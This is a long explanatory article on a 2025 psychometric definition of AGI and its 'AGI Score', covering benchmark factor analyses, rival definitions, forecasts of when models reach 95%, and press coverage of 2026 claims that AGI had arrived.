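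He used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. Each of the five benchmarks, once standardized, contributes one unit of variation, and the first component accounted for 4.5 of the five units, or 90%. In people, the figure is typically 40% to 60%.

Part of this is because newer models tend to be better at everything, which makes all the scores rise together. To correct for that, Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark's scores, and separately compared models released within a few months of one another.

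| Models compared on the five benchmarks | Number of models | Variation captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 19 | 90% |
| All models, with the trend over time removed | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

A strong general factor remains after either correction. The "fall" in the title is the drop from 92% to 77%, which Krakauer attributes to companies starting to specialize their models. For models released after September 2024, he reports 64% on a smaller set of four benchmarks, along with signs of a second factor. But only four models had the necessary scores, which is too few for a statistical test. Even the earlier drop is based on just two groups of seven models. Some of that drop may also have occurred because the best models were approaching full marks on some benchmarks, which left less variation to correlate.

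Krakauer then removed the general factor. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and grade-school word problems with programming (0.53). Most other pairs correlated negatively, which he interprets as trade-offs between abilities, and the average over all ten pairs was −0.24. But a negative average is almost guaranteed here. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so after it is removed, each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero. If those scores vary by similar amounts, their correlations will average about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

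The positive pairs are more informative, and they don't match the domains in the 2025 definition. Word problems and competition problems both belong to its mathematics domain, yet each was paired with a test from another field. The simplest explanation may be difficulty, because the two easier benchmarks formed one pair and the two harder ones formed the other. Either way, the result doesn't support applying the human categories to machines.

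It doesn't refute the AGI Score either. None of the five benchmarks tests hearing, vision, speed or lasting memory. If every model lacks an ability, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did with long-term storage, that ability creates no differences between them and can't weaken the general factor. Krakauer points out that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. The AGI Score measures how many abilities a model has. Researchers can't yet run the same analysis on the ten domains, because two scored models are far too few.

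Krakauer also cites a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who analyzed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They thought "achievement" described this factor better than "intelligence", since the benchmarks mostly reflected acquired knowledge and gave little evidence of fluid reasoning.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues also start with human cognition, but they draw on more than test scores, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. For example, an injury that destroys a patient's ability to form new memories can reveal how important that ability is, even if it hardly varies among the people who take intelligence tests.

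They arrive at eight basic faculties and two composite ones, problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others. The table shows roughly where the 2025 definition tests something similar.

| DeepMind faculty | Nearest part of the 2025 definition |
|---|---|
| Perception | Vision and hearing |
| Generation | Writing, voice and pointer control |
| Attention | No separate score |
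| Learning | Long-term storage and adaptation |
| Memory | General knowledge and the three memory domains |
| Reasoning | Deduction and induction |
| Metacognition | Avoiding hallucination, in part |
| Executive functions | Planning and adaptation |
| Problem solving | Mathematics, in part |
| Social cognition | Theory of mind, empathy and facial expressions |

Hallucination fits more naturally in the DeepMind list than in CHC theory, because a model that can detect gaps in its knowledge can decline to answer. The list also includes forgetting as a useful ability, since a system has to discard wrong or outdated information.

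The group wants private tests, an independent audit, and several tasks in different formats for each faculty, so that one odd format can't decide the result. Using several formats would catch many problems like the gap between verbal and visual puzzles. The group also wants every result to include an estimate of uncertainty. Hanna and Bender had mocked the AGI Score, which is reported as a single 57%, for lacking confidence intervals.

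DeepMind's method produces a profile with no total score. A system below the human median in any faculty has a significant weakness, and strength elsewhere doesn't cancel it. A system above the median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. Even a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would need further study, because no practical sample can capture the full range of human ability.

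Burnell and colleagues are also more cautious about the link between people and machines. They think some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for AI, and they expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit their list. They admit that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to practical work.

The framework does not yet provide scores to compare with 57%. The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, and the group found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. When Google announced the framework in March 2026, Burnell and colleagues launched a public competition on Kaggle, a data-science website, to create the missing tests.

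### An artificial scientist

Michael Timothy Bennett, a researcher at the Australian National University, set out a different approach in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), seven months before the CHC-based proposal. He considers definitions based on human-level performance intuitive but too centered on people and hard to quantify. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with limited resources, and AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system would have to choose and carry out useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance gathering new knowledge with using what it already knows.

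Bennett considers one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, plus others. A system that can remember but not hear therefore ranks neither above nor below one that can hear but not remember, whereas the AGI Score might rate them equal. Bennett also counts how quickly a system learns and how much energy it uses, which the 2025 definition does not score.

He objects to treating intelligence as a property of software alone. If *f*₁ is a program, *f*₂ the hardware that turns it into behavior and *f*₃ the environment that determines whether the behavior succeeds, then success is

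*f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁))

Bennett considers a claim about the program by itself pointless, because changing the hardware or the environment can change the result even if the program stays the same. GPT-6 Astra similarly got very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses.

His definition avoids arguments about whether hearing deserves as many points as reasoning, but it has no agreed list of tasks, pass mark or grading procedure. It also still relies on a human standard, since someone has to decide how generally a scientist adapts. It differs most from the AGI Score in the importance it gives to learning. The 2025 definition gives adaptation one point and long-term storage ten, while an artificial scientist could do very little without them. A system that couldn't remember its earlier experiments would not qualify, however well it could transcribe speech or draw.

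## Forecasts of when the score will reach 95%

Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, has made the only detailed public forecast of the AGI Score. In an October 2025 article with Hiscott, he estimated a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Dan Hendrycks contributed substantially to the article, but the estimate is Khoja's own, and he does not speak for the other authors.

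Khoja's two probabilities imply a 60% chance that such a model appears in 2029 or 2030 if none has appeared by the end of 2028. The remaining 20% of the overall forecast covers later dates and the possibility that no model ever reaches 95%.

Khoja later added a note to the Substack copy of his article with Hiscott, saying that "the latest batch of models" had made him more confident in the forecast. He left both probabilities unchanged. The note is undated, so he could have meant the models of late 2025 or considerably later ones.

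### Ordinary engineering or a breakthrough

Khoja and Hiscott ask how large an advance is needed to gain each of the points GPT-5 lacked, and they sort the advances into three sizes. "Business-as-usual" work is steady research and engineering. A "standard breakthrough" is comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in 2024. A "paradigm shift" reshapes the whole field. Their example is the pretrained transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

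| Domain | Points GPT-5 lacked | Advance needed | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | 10 | Standard breakthrough | Models cannot learn after training, but the large companies are working on it |
| Speed | 7 | Business as usual | Known methods make models faster and cheaper every year |
| Working memory | 6 | Business as usual | Models already match people with text |
| Long-term retrieval | 6 | Business as usual | Anthropic's models hallucinate much less than OpenAI's |
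| Vision | 6 | Business as usual | Scores on spatial tests are rising quickly |
| Hearing | 4 | Business as usual | A startup has already done better than the large companies |
| Reasoning | 3 | Business as usual | The remaining errors seem to come from poor vision |
| General knowledge | 1 | Not discussed | |

The table lists no gap as needing a paradigm shift, so the forecast depends heavily on whether Khoja and Hiscott are right about memory storage. Their evidence is thin. They cite remarks from August 2025 by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Demis Hassabis called memory a key missing capability, Sam Altman said that people wanted it, and Dario Amodei suggested that a model might update its weights while working through a long context. These remarks are good evidence that the companies were working on memory, but weaker evidence that they were close to solving it.

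To score above 95%, a model needs at least 6 of the 10 storage points, even if it has full marks in the other nine domains. Graders award whole points, so it can lose at most four. It could lose the 2 perception points for intuitive physics and still qualify, which matters because the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that understanding how the physical world behaves may require more fundamental advances.

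Several other gaps also have to close at about the same time. If each of the seven domains discussed had a 90% chance of being good enough by the end of 2028, and the chances were independent, there would be only a 48% chance that all seven would be good enough by then. The chances are probably not independent, because general-purpose models tend to improve at many things together. Even so, a 50% forecast requires considerable confidence about each domain.

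Khoja and Hiscott don't explain how they got from the three categories to the dates. They don't estimate how often standard breakthroughs occur or how long a company would need to turn one into a product, so the two probabilities are Khoja's judgment rather than the output of a forecasting model.

### Karpathy's decade

The article was partly a reply to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who had just discussed AI progress with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Khoja and Hiscott understood him to mean that AGI was about a decade away. Fortune (2025) and Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, reported the interview the same way. But when Patel asked what would take ten years, Karpathy described an agent that someone could hire instead of an employee or intern.

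This is a different target from an AGI Score above 95%. An employee has to learn a particular job and do it reliably for months, whereas the AGI Score excludes specialist knowledge and is not meant to predict automation. The score also tests abilities an office worker does not need, such as repeating a drum pattern or saying which of two notes is higher, so either milestone could come first. Khoja and Hiscott acknowledge that their definition may not match what Karpathy had in mind.

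The obstacles are largely the same, though. Karpathy mentioned continual learning, the use of images and sound, and the ability to operate a computer, and GPT-5 lost points on all three. He also agreed that the problems were solvable. He based his ten-year estimate on about 15 years of watching other people's predictions. "If I just average it out," he told Patel, "it just feels like a decade to me."

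Their main disagreement may be about how big an advance continual learning needs. Karpathy recalled two or three "seismic shifts" in AI during his career, or one every five to eight years. If continual learning needs another shift of that size, the end of 2028 would be early and a decade would look reasonable. If it needs only an advance like the first reasoning models, Khoja's dates would be more plausible. Neither offered evidence that could settle this.

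Karpathy soon became much more impressed by agents. In December 2025, after trying new coding tools, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes this as a complete reversal. But the words Wiblin quotes are about programming and don't include a new date.

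Wiblin found no progress on continual learning that would explain the change. He thinks companies trained their models with more data and computing power until errors became rare enough for long programming projects to succeed. If he is right, agents became far more useful without a breakthrough in the domain where GPT-5 had lost the most points. Useful agents can therefore arrive earlier than forecast even if the AGI Score rises more slowly than forecast.

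As of July 2026, models still fell well short of Karpathy's employee. Wiblin reports that on GDPval, a set of well-defined professional tasks, AI graders preferred a person's work to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. But on AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of work in jobs such as product management, the same model met all of a task's requirements only about 3% of the time.

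### Extending the line from GPT-4 to GPT-5

There is also a simple way to get a date from the published scores. GPT-5 came out about 29 months after GPT-4, and its score of 57% was 30 points higher. At the same rate, the remaining 38 points to 95% would take

38 ÷ (30 ÷ 29) ≈ 37 months

which leads to the late summer of 2028. That is close to Khoja's date for a 50% chance, but the agreement adds little support, because a straight line through two points always fits perfectly. The same two scores are equally consistent with progress that is speeding up or slowing down.

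The rate is also questionable because vision and hearing supplied 10 of the 30 points, and a model can gain a new kind of input only once. Another 10 points came from mathematics and from reading and writing, where GPT-5 already has full marks. The table shows how the date changes if the rate excludes these gains.

| Gains included in the rate | Points gained in 29 months | Date for 95% |
|---|---|---|
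| All ten domains | 30 | Late summer 2028 |
| Without vision and hearing | 20 | Early 2030 |
| Without vision, hearing, mathematics, and reading and writing | 10 | Late 2034 |

The later dates are not better forecasts than the earlier ones. GPT-5 still had 10 points to gain in vision and hearing, for example, so further progress there will still raise the score. The method gives dates from 2028 to 2034, depending on which past gains seem repeatable, so it is a poor basis for choosing between Khoja's dates and a forecast of a decade.

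A more serious problem is that 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked are in storage, retrieval and speed, where Hendrycks and colleagues gave it the same scores as GPT-4. A model above 95% would need at least 19 of those 23 points. The straight-line forecast holds only if these three domains, which contributed nothing for 29 months, soon supply about half of all further progress.

Progress in domains where a model already has full marks can't bring its score closer to 95%. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a midyear check of AI predictions, several AI systems scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a year after the best models failed to solve the sixth problem. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so that improvement would not raise its AGI score.

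The line could also be too pessimistic. Improvement earns no points until a model reaches a pass mark, so GPT-5 may have been closer than GPT-4 to some of the 23 points without earning any of them. Several abilities could then reach their pass marks in a single generation of models. General progress also seems to have accelerated in September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The period from GPT-4 to GPT-5 includes 18 months at the slower pace and 11 at the faster one, so its average may understate the current rate.

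### The first year

In the original paper's one forecast, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that barriers such as hallucination and continual learning made a score of 100% "unlikely in the next year". This was a cautious prediction, since 100% requires every point, including those for judging rhythm, tracing mazes and reacting quickly.

The prediction was almost certainly correct, but the evidence is indirect because Hendrycks and colleagues had not listed a score for any newer model by August 2026. GPT-5.5 still had trouble with hallucination, and OpenAI's improved memory system did not consistently follow users' preferences. However, the very high scores of late-2026 models at reading clocks and learning unfamiliar games suggest that they would score above 57% overall, though nobody has established by how much.

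The Manifold market *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses the same threshold as Khoja's forecast. Manifold users bet mostly with play money. In the market's title, "by" means "before", so the 2029 row in the table covers releases up to the end of 2028.

| Model above 95% released before | Late October 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 19% | 12% |
| 2028 | 26% | 19% |
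| 2029 | 35% | 30% |
| 2030 | 42% | 44% |
| 2032 | 60% | 60% |
| 2035 | 70% | 70% |

Traders were less optimistic than Khoja. In December 2025, they gave a 30% chance by the end of 2028, compared with his 50%. Their figures for 2030 and 2032 suggest a little over 50% by the end of 2030, compared with his 80%. But the market had only 11 traders at the time, so one person could have moved the prices considerably. A companion market, *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, had seven. Its questions include whether US unemployment will exceed 10% first.

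The outcome of the main market also depends on whether anyone grades the model. The authors, or someone using comparable methods, must judge that it scored above 95%, and the result must appear within six months of the model's release. If nobody graded a qualifying model in time, the answer would be "no". This is a real possibility, since no grader seems to have followed up on GPT-5, and it gives traders a reason to bid lower than their forecasts of AI progress alone would justify.

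*A bad definition of AGI*, the critique on LessWrong, suggests that people could live alongside obvious AGIs for a hundred years while those systems kept failing the test, because graders turn off tools that the systems depend on. A century is an exaggeration, since anyone can revise the test. But a capable system that kept its memories in an external database might get no points for memory storage, which would limit its score to 90% however well it worked in practice.

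### What forecasters use instead

Few forecasters have adopted the score. Benjamin Todd discussed it in his 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, where he listed the definition among four prominent ones and cited GPT-5's 57% as evidence that AGI had not arrived. He expected GPT-5.4 to do better when running as an agent, particularly on memory, but highly doubted that it would reach 100%. He also guessed that 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some important abilities are hard to turn into a test.

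Todd's own forecast is for a different milestone, with about a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research and development before 2029. Khoja's 50% estimate has the same deadline, but the two do not conflict, because the 2025 definition treats automated AI research as separate from AGI.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also forecasts specific milestones. Todd describes five, the first of which is an "automated coder" that can replace an AI project's entire software engineering staff. The second is an AI that can fully automate AI research. A later one, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", must at least match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a far higher standard than matching a well-educated adult, while the automated coder is a much narrower one. Neither milestone has an obvious equivalent on a scale from 0% to 100%.

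A question on the forecasting site Metaculus instead uses a long Turing test, in which judges try to tell real people from an AI pretending to be human.

Another common measure is the length of task a model can complete, which the evaluation group METR measures by how long the task would take a human professional. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) projects that if this length doubles every 170 days, models will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. That is between eight and nine doublings, or almost a 400-fold increase. The author was not very confident about extending the trend that far, partly because growth in computing power would probably slow.

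These forecasts draw on many measurements but cover a narrow range of work. Wiblin points out that METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software problems and that the people who set the human times were new to the code. By mid-2026, the best models could often complete tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR no longer had enough harder tasks to measure them properly. METR's usual standard is also only a 50% success rate. By its rule of thumb, a model at that level always succeeds at about a third of the tasks, sometimes at another third, and never at the rest.

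Wiblin's preferred single measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI, the research organization that publishes it, fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scores 126. In data from September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162 (90% confidence interval 159–166). Wiblin's list of the works he discusses includes the index, METR's measurements and the AI Futures Project's forecasts, but not the 2025 definition.

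The index is the main evidence that progress has accelerated. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models without a reasoning mode and another to the record-setting reasoning models. The first rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. Fable 5 was slightly above the second line when Anthropic released it in June 2026. By September, that line had reached about 165 and no model in the data had beaten Fable 5, but the gap between its score and the line was still within the range Epoch AI expected.

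These results can't be reliably converted into AGI Scores. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points and the AGI Score by 30, but storage, retrieval and speed did not improve. There is therefore no reason to expect the next 12 index points to bring a fixed share of the AGI Score points still missing. If the two measures did keep rising in the same ratio, Fable 5's lead of about 12 index points over GPT-5 would be worth around 16 AGI Score points, for a total of 73%.

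The index also has no level that stands for AGI. Forecasters have enough measurements to estimate how fast models are improving on it, but they cannot use it to predict when models will reach human ability unless someone first decides which number would qualify. On the AGI Score, 100% stands for AGI, but only two measurements have been published. A forecaster would need scores for several more models, and obtaining them takes much more work than adding a benchmark result to a database.

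## Press coverage and the 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

Dan Hendrycks announced the definition on October 16, 2025, saying that GPT-5 was 58% "of the way to AGI" (the corrected figure is 57%). This wording presents the total as a distance already covered. In the paper, he and his co-authors are more careful, warning that the total can mislead and should appear alongside the ten domain results.

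Hendrycks and colleagues encouraged that reading to some extent. They write on the definition's website that the scores "concretely quantify both rapid progress and the substantial gap remaining before AGI". In the same introduction, they mention the uneven profile and the lack of lasting memory, but not the problem with adding the domains together. A reporter who read only that page would have had little reason to treat the total with caution.

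### The first reports

Most of the early coverage seems to have come from newsletters, trade sites and podcasts. The Center for AI Safety itself published one of the first accounts, *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms*, in its AI Safety Newsletter. It emphasized memory, calling long-term storage "the critical bottleneck", and explained why a long context window does not solve the problem.

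The newsletter also made two mistakes. It referred to "the anticipated GPT-5", although OpenAI had released the model in August, so a reader could mistake the 58% score for a projection. It reported that "current models" score near 0% on storage, but Hendrycks and colleagues had published scores for only two models, both from OpenAI.

On October 23, the cybersecurity news site Red Hot Cyber called the work a milestone and, in its headline, the first global standard. "Proposal" would have been more accurate, since no international body had adopted it. The article did report that the scores were uneven and that the model scored zero for long-term memory.

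Podcasters emphasized the total score. The AI Daily Brief went further than Hendrycks with the title *GPT-5 Is 58% AGI*, which makes AGI a matter of degree. Under the definition, a system either meets the standard for AGI or doesn't, and GPT-5 did not. Another podcast, Everyday AI Made Simple, presented an "AGI Scorecard" on which 58% was "a major leap forward" from GPT-4's 27%. Some of that rise came from adding speech and image capabilities.

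The way the paper presents its scores may have caused a different mistake. An English-language report by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr appears to treat GPT-5's "9%" for general knowledge as the share of questions it answered correctly. The figure means 9 of 10 possible points, so this reading makes one of GPT-5's best results look like one of its worst.

Part of the early hostility was about presentation. The LessWrong critique *A bad definition of AGI* makes fun of the long author list and the definition's own web domain. Neither affects whether the tests are good, but a famous group of authors and a single memorable number probably helped the proposal spread faster than its caveats.

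### Two established magazines

About a month after the announcement, Deni Ellis Béchard wrote in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* about the expert panel that would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. He asked how the panel would decide and discussed the Turing test, chess, Go and the bar exam, but he did not mention the new score, an obvious candidate.

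His own view would be a reason not to use it. He argues that machine intelligence looks uneven because people measure it against themselves, although human abilities are uneven too. For example, people reason flexibly but can store far less information than a computer.

*Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026), published by Fortune in March 2026, is the fullest account in an established outlet. Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. Fridman's unusual test was whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought it could, and added that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. Later in the conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

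Kahn contrasted this claim with GPT-5's score of 57%. He named Hendrycks and Bengio, explained where the ten domains came from, and concluded that GPT-5 fell far short of a well-educated adult. The podcast had treated almost the same number as a leap forward. Both descriptions are defensible, because Kahn compared GPT-5 with 100% and the podcast compared it with GPT-4.

His account left out GPT-4's score, the zero for memory storage, and the authors' doubts about the total. He quoted no outside expert on the score and repeated as fact the authors' claim that CHC theory is the most empirically validated model of human cognition. He correctly called GPT-5 the most capable system tested, but the authors tested only two systems.

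A bigger problem was that Kahn used an old score to judge "today's best AI models." He concluded that they still lacked the breadth and depth of human abilities, and one of his main pieces of evidence was the 57% scored by a model from the previous August. OpenAI had released newer models since then, so the score was already a poor description of the best AI available, though his conclusion may well have been right.

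Others besides Huang also took seriously the idea that AGI already exists. Erika Johnson reports for the University of California that four academics at its San Diego campus, from philosophy, linguistics and data science, discussed the question in an invited Comment for Nature. She also cites a Turing test at the same university in which people picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time. A system can pass that test by typing convincingly for a few minutes. It doesn't have to see, hear or retain memories until the next day, so a model could pass with a low AGI Score.

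### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman called the model a "generational leap" and personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He expected that in a few years, people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

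According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, a reporter then asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. He answered that the term was no longer connected to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a concept about the company's mission and spirit. Under the October 2025 version of that agreement, an expert panel would have had to verify a formal declaration. By September 2026 such a declaration had no contractual effect, so Brockman could make one without having to prove it.

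Huang followed three days later. Wu (吴, 2026) quotes his post in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an article on what would count as the real arrival of AGI. Huang said that the path from ChatGPT through the reasoning model o1 to Astra had taken only four years, and that AGI had arrived. He had already said so in March, before Astra came out, on the basis of Fridman's billion-dollar company. Wu notes that Huang also emphasized Nvidia's computing power, and sees the declarations partly as a way to influence investors and markets. Huang's commercial interest is a reason to ask what evidence he had in mind, though it doesn't make him wrong.

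OpenAI's leaders did not agree with one another either. Wu reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently called AGI an extremely vague term and nearly dismissed it as irrelevant marketing. Huxiu reports that three OpenAI executives gave different answers about how far the company had come. One expected AGI by the end of the year, another gave a figure of 80%, and Brockman made his remark about mission and spirit. The 80% can't be compared with GPT-5's 57%, which is a sum of scores on a published list of tasks.

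Huxiu also argues that the disagreement itself proves AGI has not arrived, because the arguments would stop if it had. This is unconvincing because people who use different definitions can keep disagreeing however capable the systems become. Its evidence about reliability is better. GPT-6 could work alone for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate was good enough, but for only 70 minutes if the standard was 80%. Huxiu also reports that a San Francisco shop run entirely by an AI lost $62,000 in its first four months, fell behind on rent and approved staff leave too readily, which suggests that Fridman's billion-dollar company was still some way off.

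Other critics focused on the test results. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, from October 2026, reports warnings from independent researchers and benchmark creators that Astra's record scores depended on heavy prompt optimization. On ARC-AGI-3, at least, a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between moves mattered more. Wu explains that difference and warns readers not to convert Astra's 99.9% on the games into "99.9% AGI". The title "GPT-5 Is 58% AGI" had similarly turned a score on a broader test into a percentage of AGI.

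### What the replies used instead of the score

Gary Marcus co-wrote the 2025 definition with 32 others, but he answered Huang with a different test, according to AGI Society, an organization of researchers who work on general AI. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence that a system deserved the "G" in AGI.

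This gives a clear condition without ten domain scores or a formula, so it is easier to apply to a new model than the 2025 definition. Marcus could have pointed out that GPT-5 had failed that definition with a score of 57%, but that score would have added little because Huang was talking about Astra.

AGI Society pointed out that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It compared Astra against many proposed tests, including Turing's imitation game, a test of whether a robot could make coffee in an unfamiliar home, ARC-AGI and DeepMind's levels. For the imitation game, its comparison table uses evidence from earlier GPT models. The text introducing the table mentions psychometric testing as a general approach but does not name the CHC-based definition or give an AGI Score.

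Its results include a score of 57.2% for Astra, using tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. That figure is almost identical to GPT-5's AGI Score, but the exam score is the share of expert questions a model got right, while the AGI Score is a sum of points for tasks as varied as repeating a drum pattern and remembering a grocery list.

Most of Astra's other published results would also be weak evidence of its AGI Score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 100% on ExploitBench, and record results in science, programming and professional work. But GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, and the definition leaves out specialist professional knowledge. AGI Society reports 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, but the related point in the definition is for moving a pointer as fast as a person. Of all these results,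 the one on ARC-AGI-3 relates most closely to a point that GPT-5 lacked, which is the single point for adaptation.

AGI Society also questioned which system should get credit for a result. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof and that it then used Astra to formalize and verify it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when AGI Society wrote about it. Even if the proof is correct, discovering it can't count as an ability of Astra. GPT-5's points for hearing probably depended similarly on other models inside ChatGPT.

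Some researchers rejected the assumption behind all these tests that general intelligence requires high performance in many areas. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but he considers them general because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. By that standard, GPT-4 was already AGI, despite its AGI Score of 27%. The AGI Score combines how many abilities a system has with how good it is at them, so it can't measure generality separately.

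Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet or use vast computing power for simple questions, and that it would learn better than people do from less material. The AGI Score does not account for this either, since a model gets the same points however much data it needed in training. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, had used Astra and found that it did things he could already do, only faster, and he thought it lacked a creative spark.

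Rebecca Johnson, one of the Australian specialists in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), thought AGI had no single test or stable definition. Huxiu compares four definitions, based on economic value, efficient learning, DeepMind's cognitive profile and the acceleration of research. A year after its announcement, the CHC-based definition was one proposal among many, and commentators could discuss the biggest AGI claim so far without mentioning it.

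### An audit of definitions

The closest examination of how the 2025 definition bears on such claims appeared in June 2026, three months before Astra. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) asked whether a public body could settle a dispute using each of five kinds of AGI definition: superior performance on tasks, economic substitution, DeepMind's levels, psychometric comparison and efficient learning. He used the CHC-based definition for the psychometric kind.

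| Criterion | Grade for the 2025 definition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can apply it | High | It draws on a century of psychological test design |
| It requires breadth | High | Theory fixes the domains in advance, so a system can't qualify on a few favorable ones |
| It is explicit about autonomy | Partial | It does not specify whether answering prompts is enough |
| It specifies whom to compare with | High | It names the well-educated adult |
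| Its standard stays stable | Partial | Weights, test adaptations and memory conditions remain open to choice |

No definition got a high grade on every criterion. The 2025 definition tied for the best grades with the definition based on efficient learning, which Aguilera Briones represents with the ARC-AGI tests.

Two of the high grades seem generous. Aguilera Briones thinks the comparison with a well-educated adult rests on population norms, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not give their full set of tests to a sample of such adults. The tests are also harder to apply than the first grade implies, since many depend on the judgment of whoever scores them. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that a repeatable test may still measure something different in a machine than in a person.

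He then applied the definitions to an argument he had written to represent a common case for saying that AGI has arrived. It held that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the performance definition could support the argument, provided that everyone accepted the selected tasks as broad enough. The economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers across the economy. DeepMind's levels, the ARC-AGI results and the CHC-based profile did not support the argument.

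The argument depends on using "well-educated adult" in two senses. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so someone could fairly claim that it matched such an adult in those domains. But the 2025 definition requires a match across all the domains, and GPT-5 had no lasting memory, so a claim that it met the definition's standard can't rest only on the domains where it did well.

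Aguilera Briones considers the reply that the stricter definitions require the wrong things. If a system can do most of what an educated adult is paid to do, perhaps it shouldn't matter that it has a different kind of memory. He treats this as an argument for choosing another definition, and thinks whoever makes it should do so openly and disclose what they stand to gain. The same rule would apply to the team behind the 2025 definition, who chose the tests and the weights and graded both models.

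One researcher selected the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the grades, and nobody has checked whether others would assign the same grades. His conclusions also rest on sources from 2024 and 2025. The audit therefore supports the limited claim that GPT-5's profile did not justify calling it AGI under this definition. Astra has no profile, so the audit can't show whether calling it AGI would be justified.

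### Later academic use

Researchers began using the domain scores almost immediately, and Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* appeared within the same month. It uses the original score of 58% for GPT-5, as do the newsletter and the podcasts, while the website and Kahn use 57%. The difference does not mean that the model got worse or that two groups tested it.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition for a very different purpose, to study whether people who hand more of their thinking to AI could lose some of their own reasoning ability. Its mathematical model tracks how people's fluid intelligence, their crystallized intelligence and the overall capability of machines change over time. As machines improve, they alter how quickly each human ability grows or declines and how much one supports the other.

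In the model, AI can improve or weaken human abilities, depending on the assumptions. If fluid reasoning contributes too little to the growth of knowledge, the stable state in which people keep both abilities can disappear. Jolakoski and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since the existing studies of AI use are mostly short and don't establish permanent decline.

The paper cites the ten domains of the 2025 definition as a framework for machine capability and reduces them to the same two dimensions. This keeps the equations manageable but loses much of the information in the original profile. Long-term storage, hearing and speed are no longer separate, so GPT-5's zero for memory no longer stands out. The paper is evidence that other researchers find the domains useful, but it doesn't test whether the domains fit machines.

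### No published score after GPT-5

No one appears to have published a full AGI Score for any model released after GPT-5, or for any model from Anthropic, Google or another company besides OpenAI. The authors' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. The debate about Astra in September and October produced claims, benchmark results and competing definitions, but apparently no new score.

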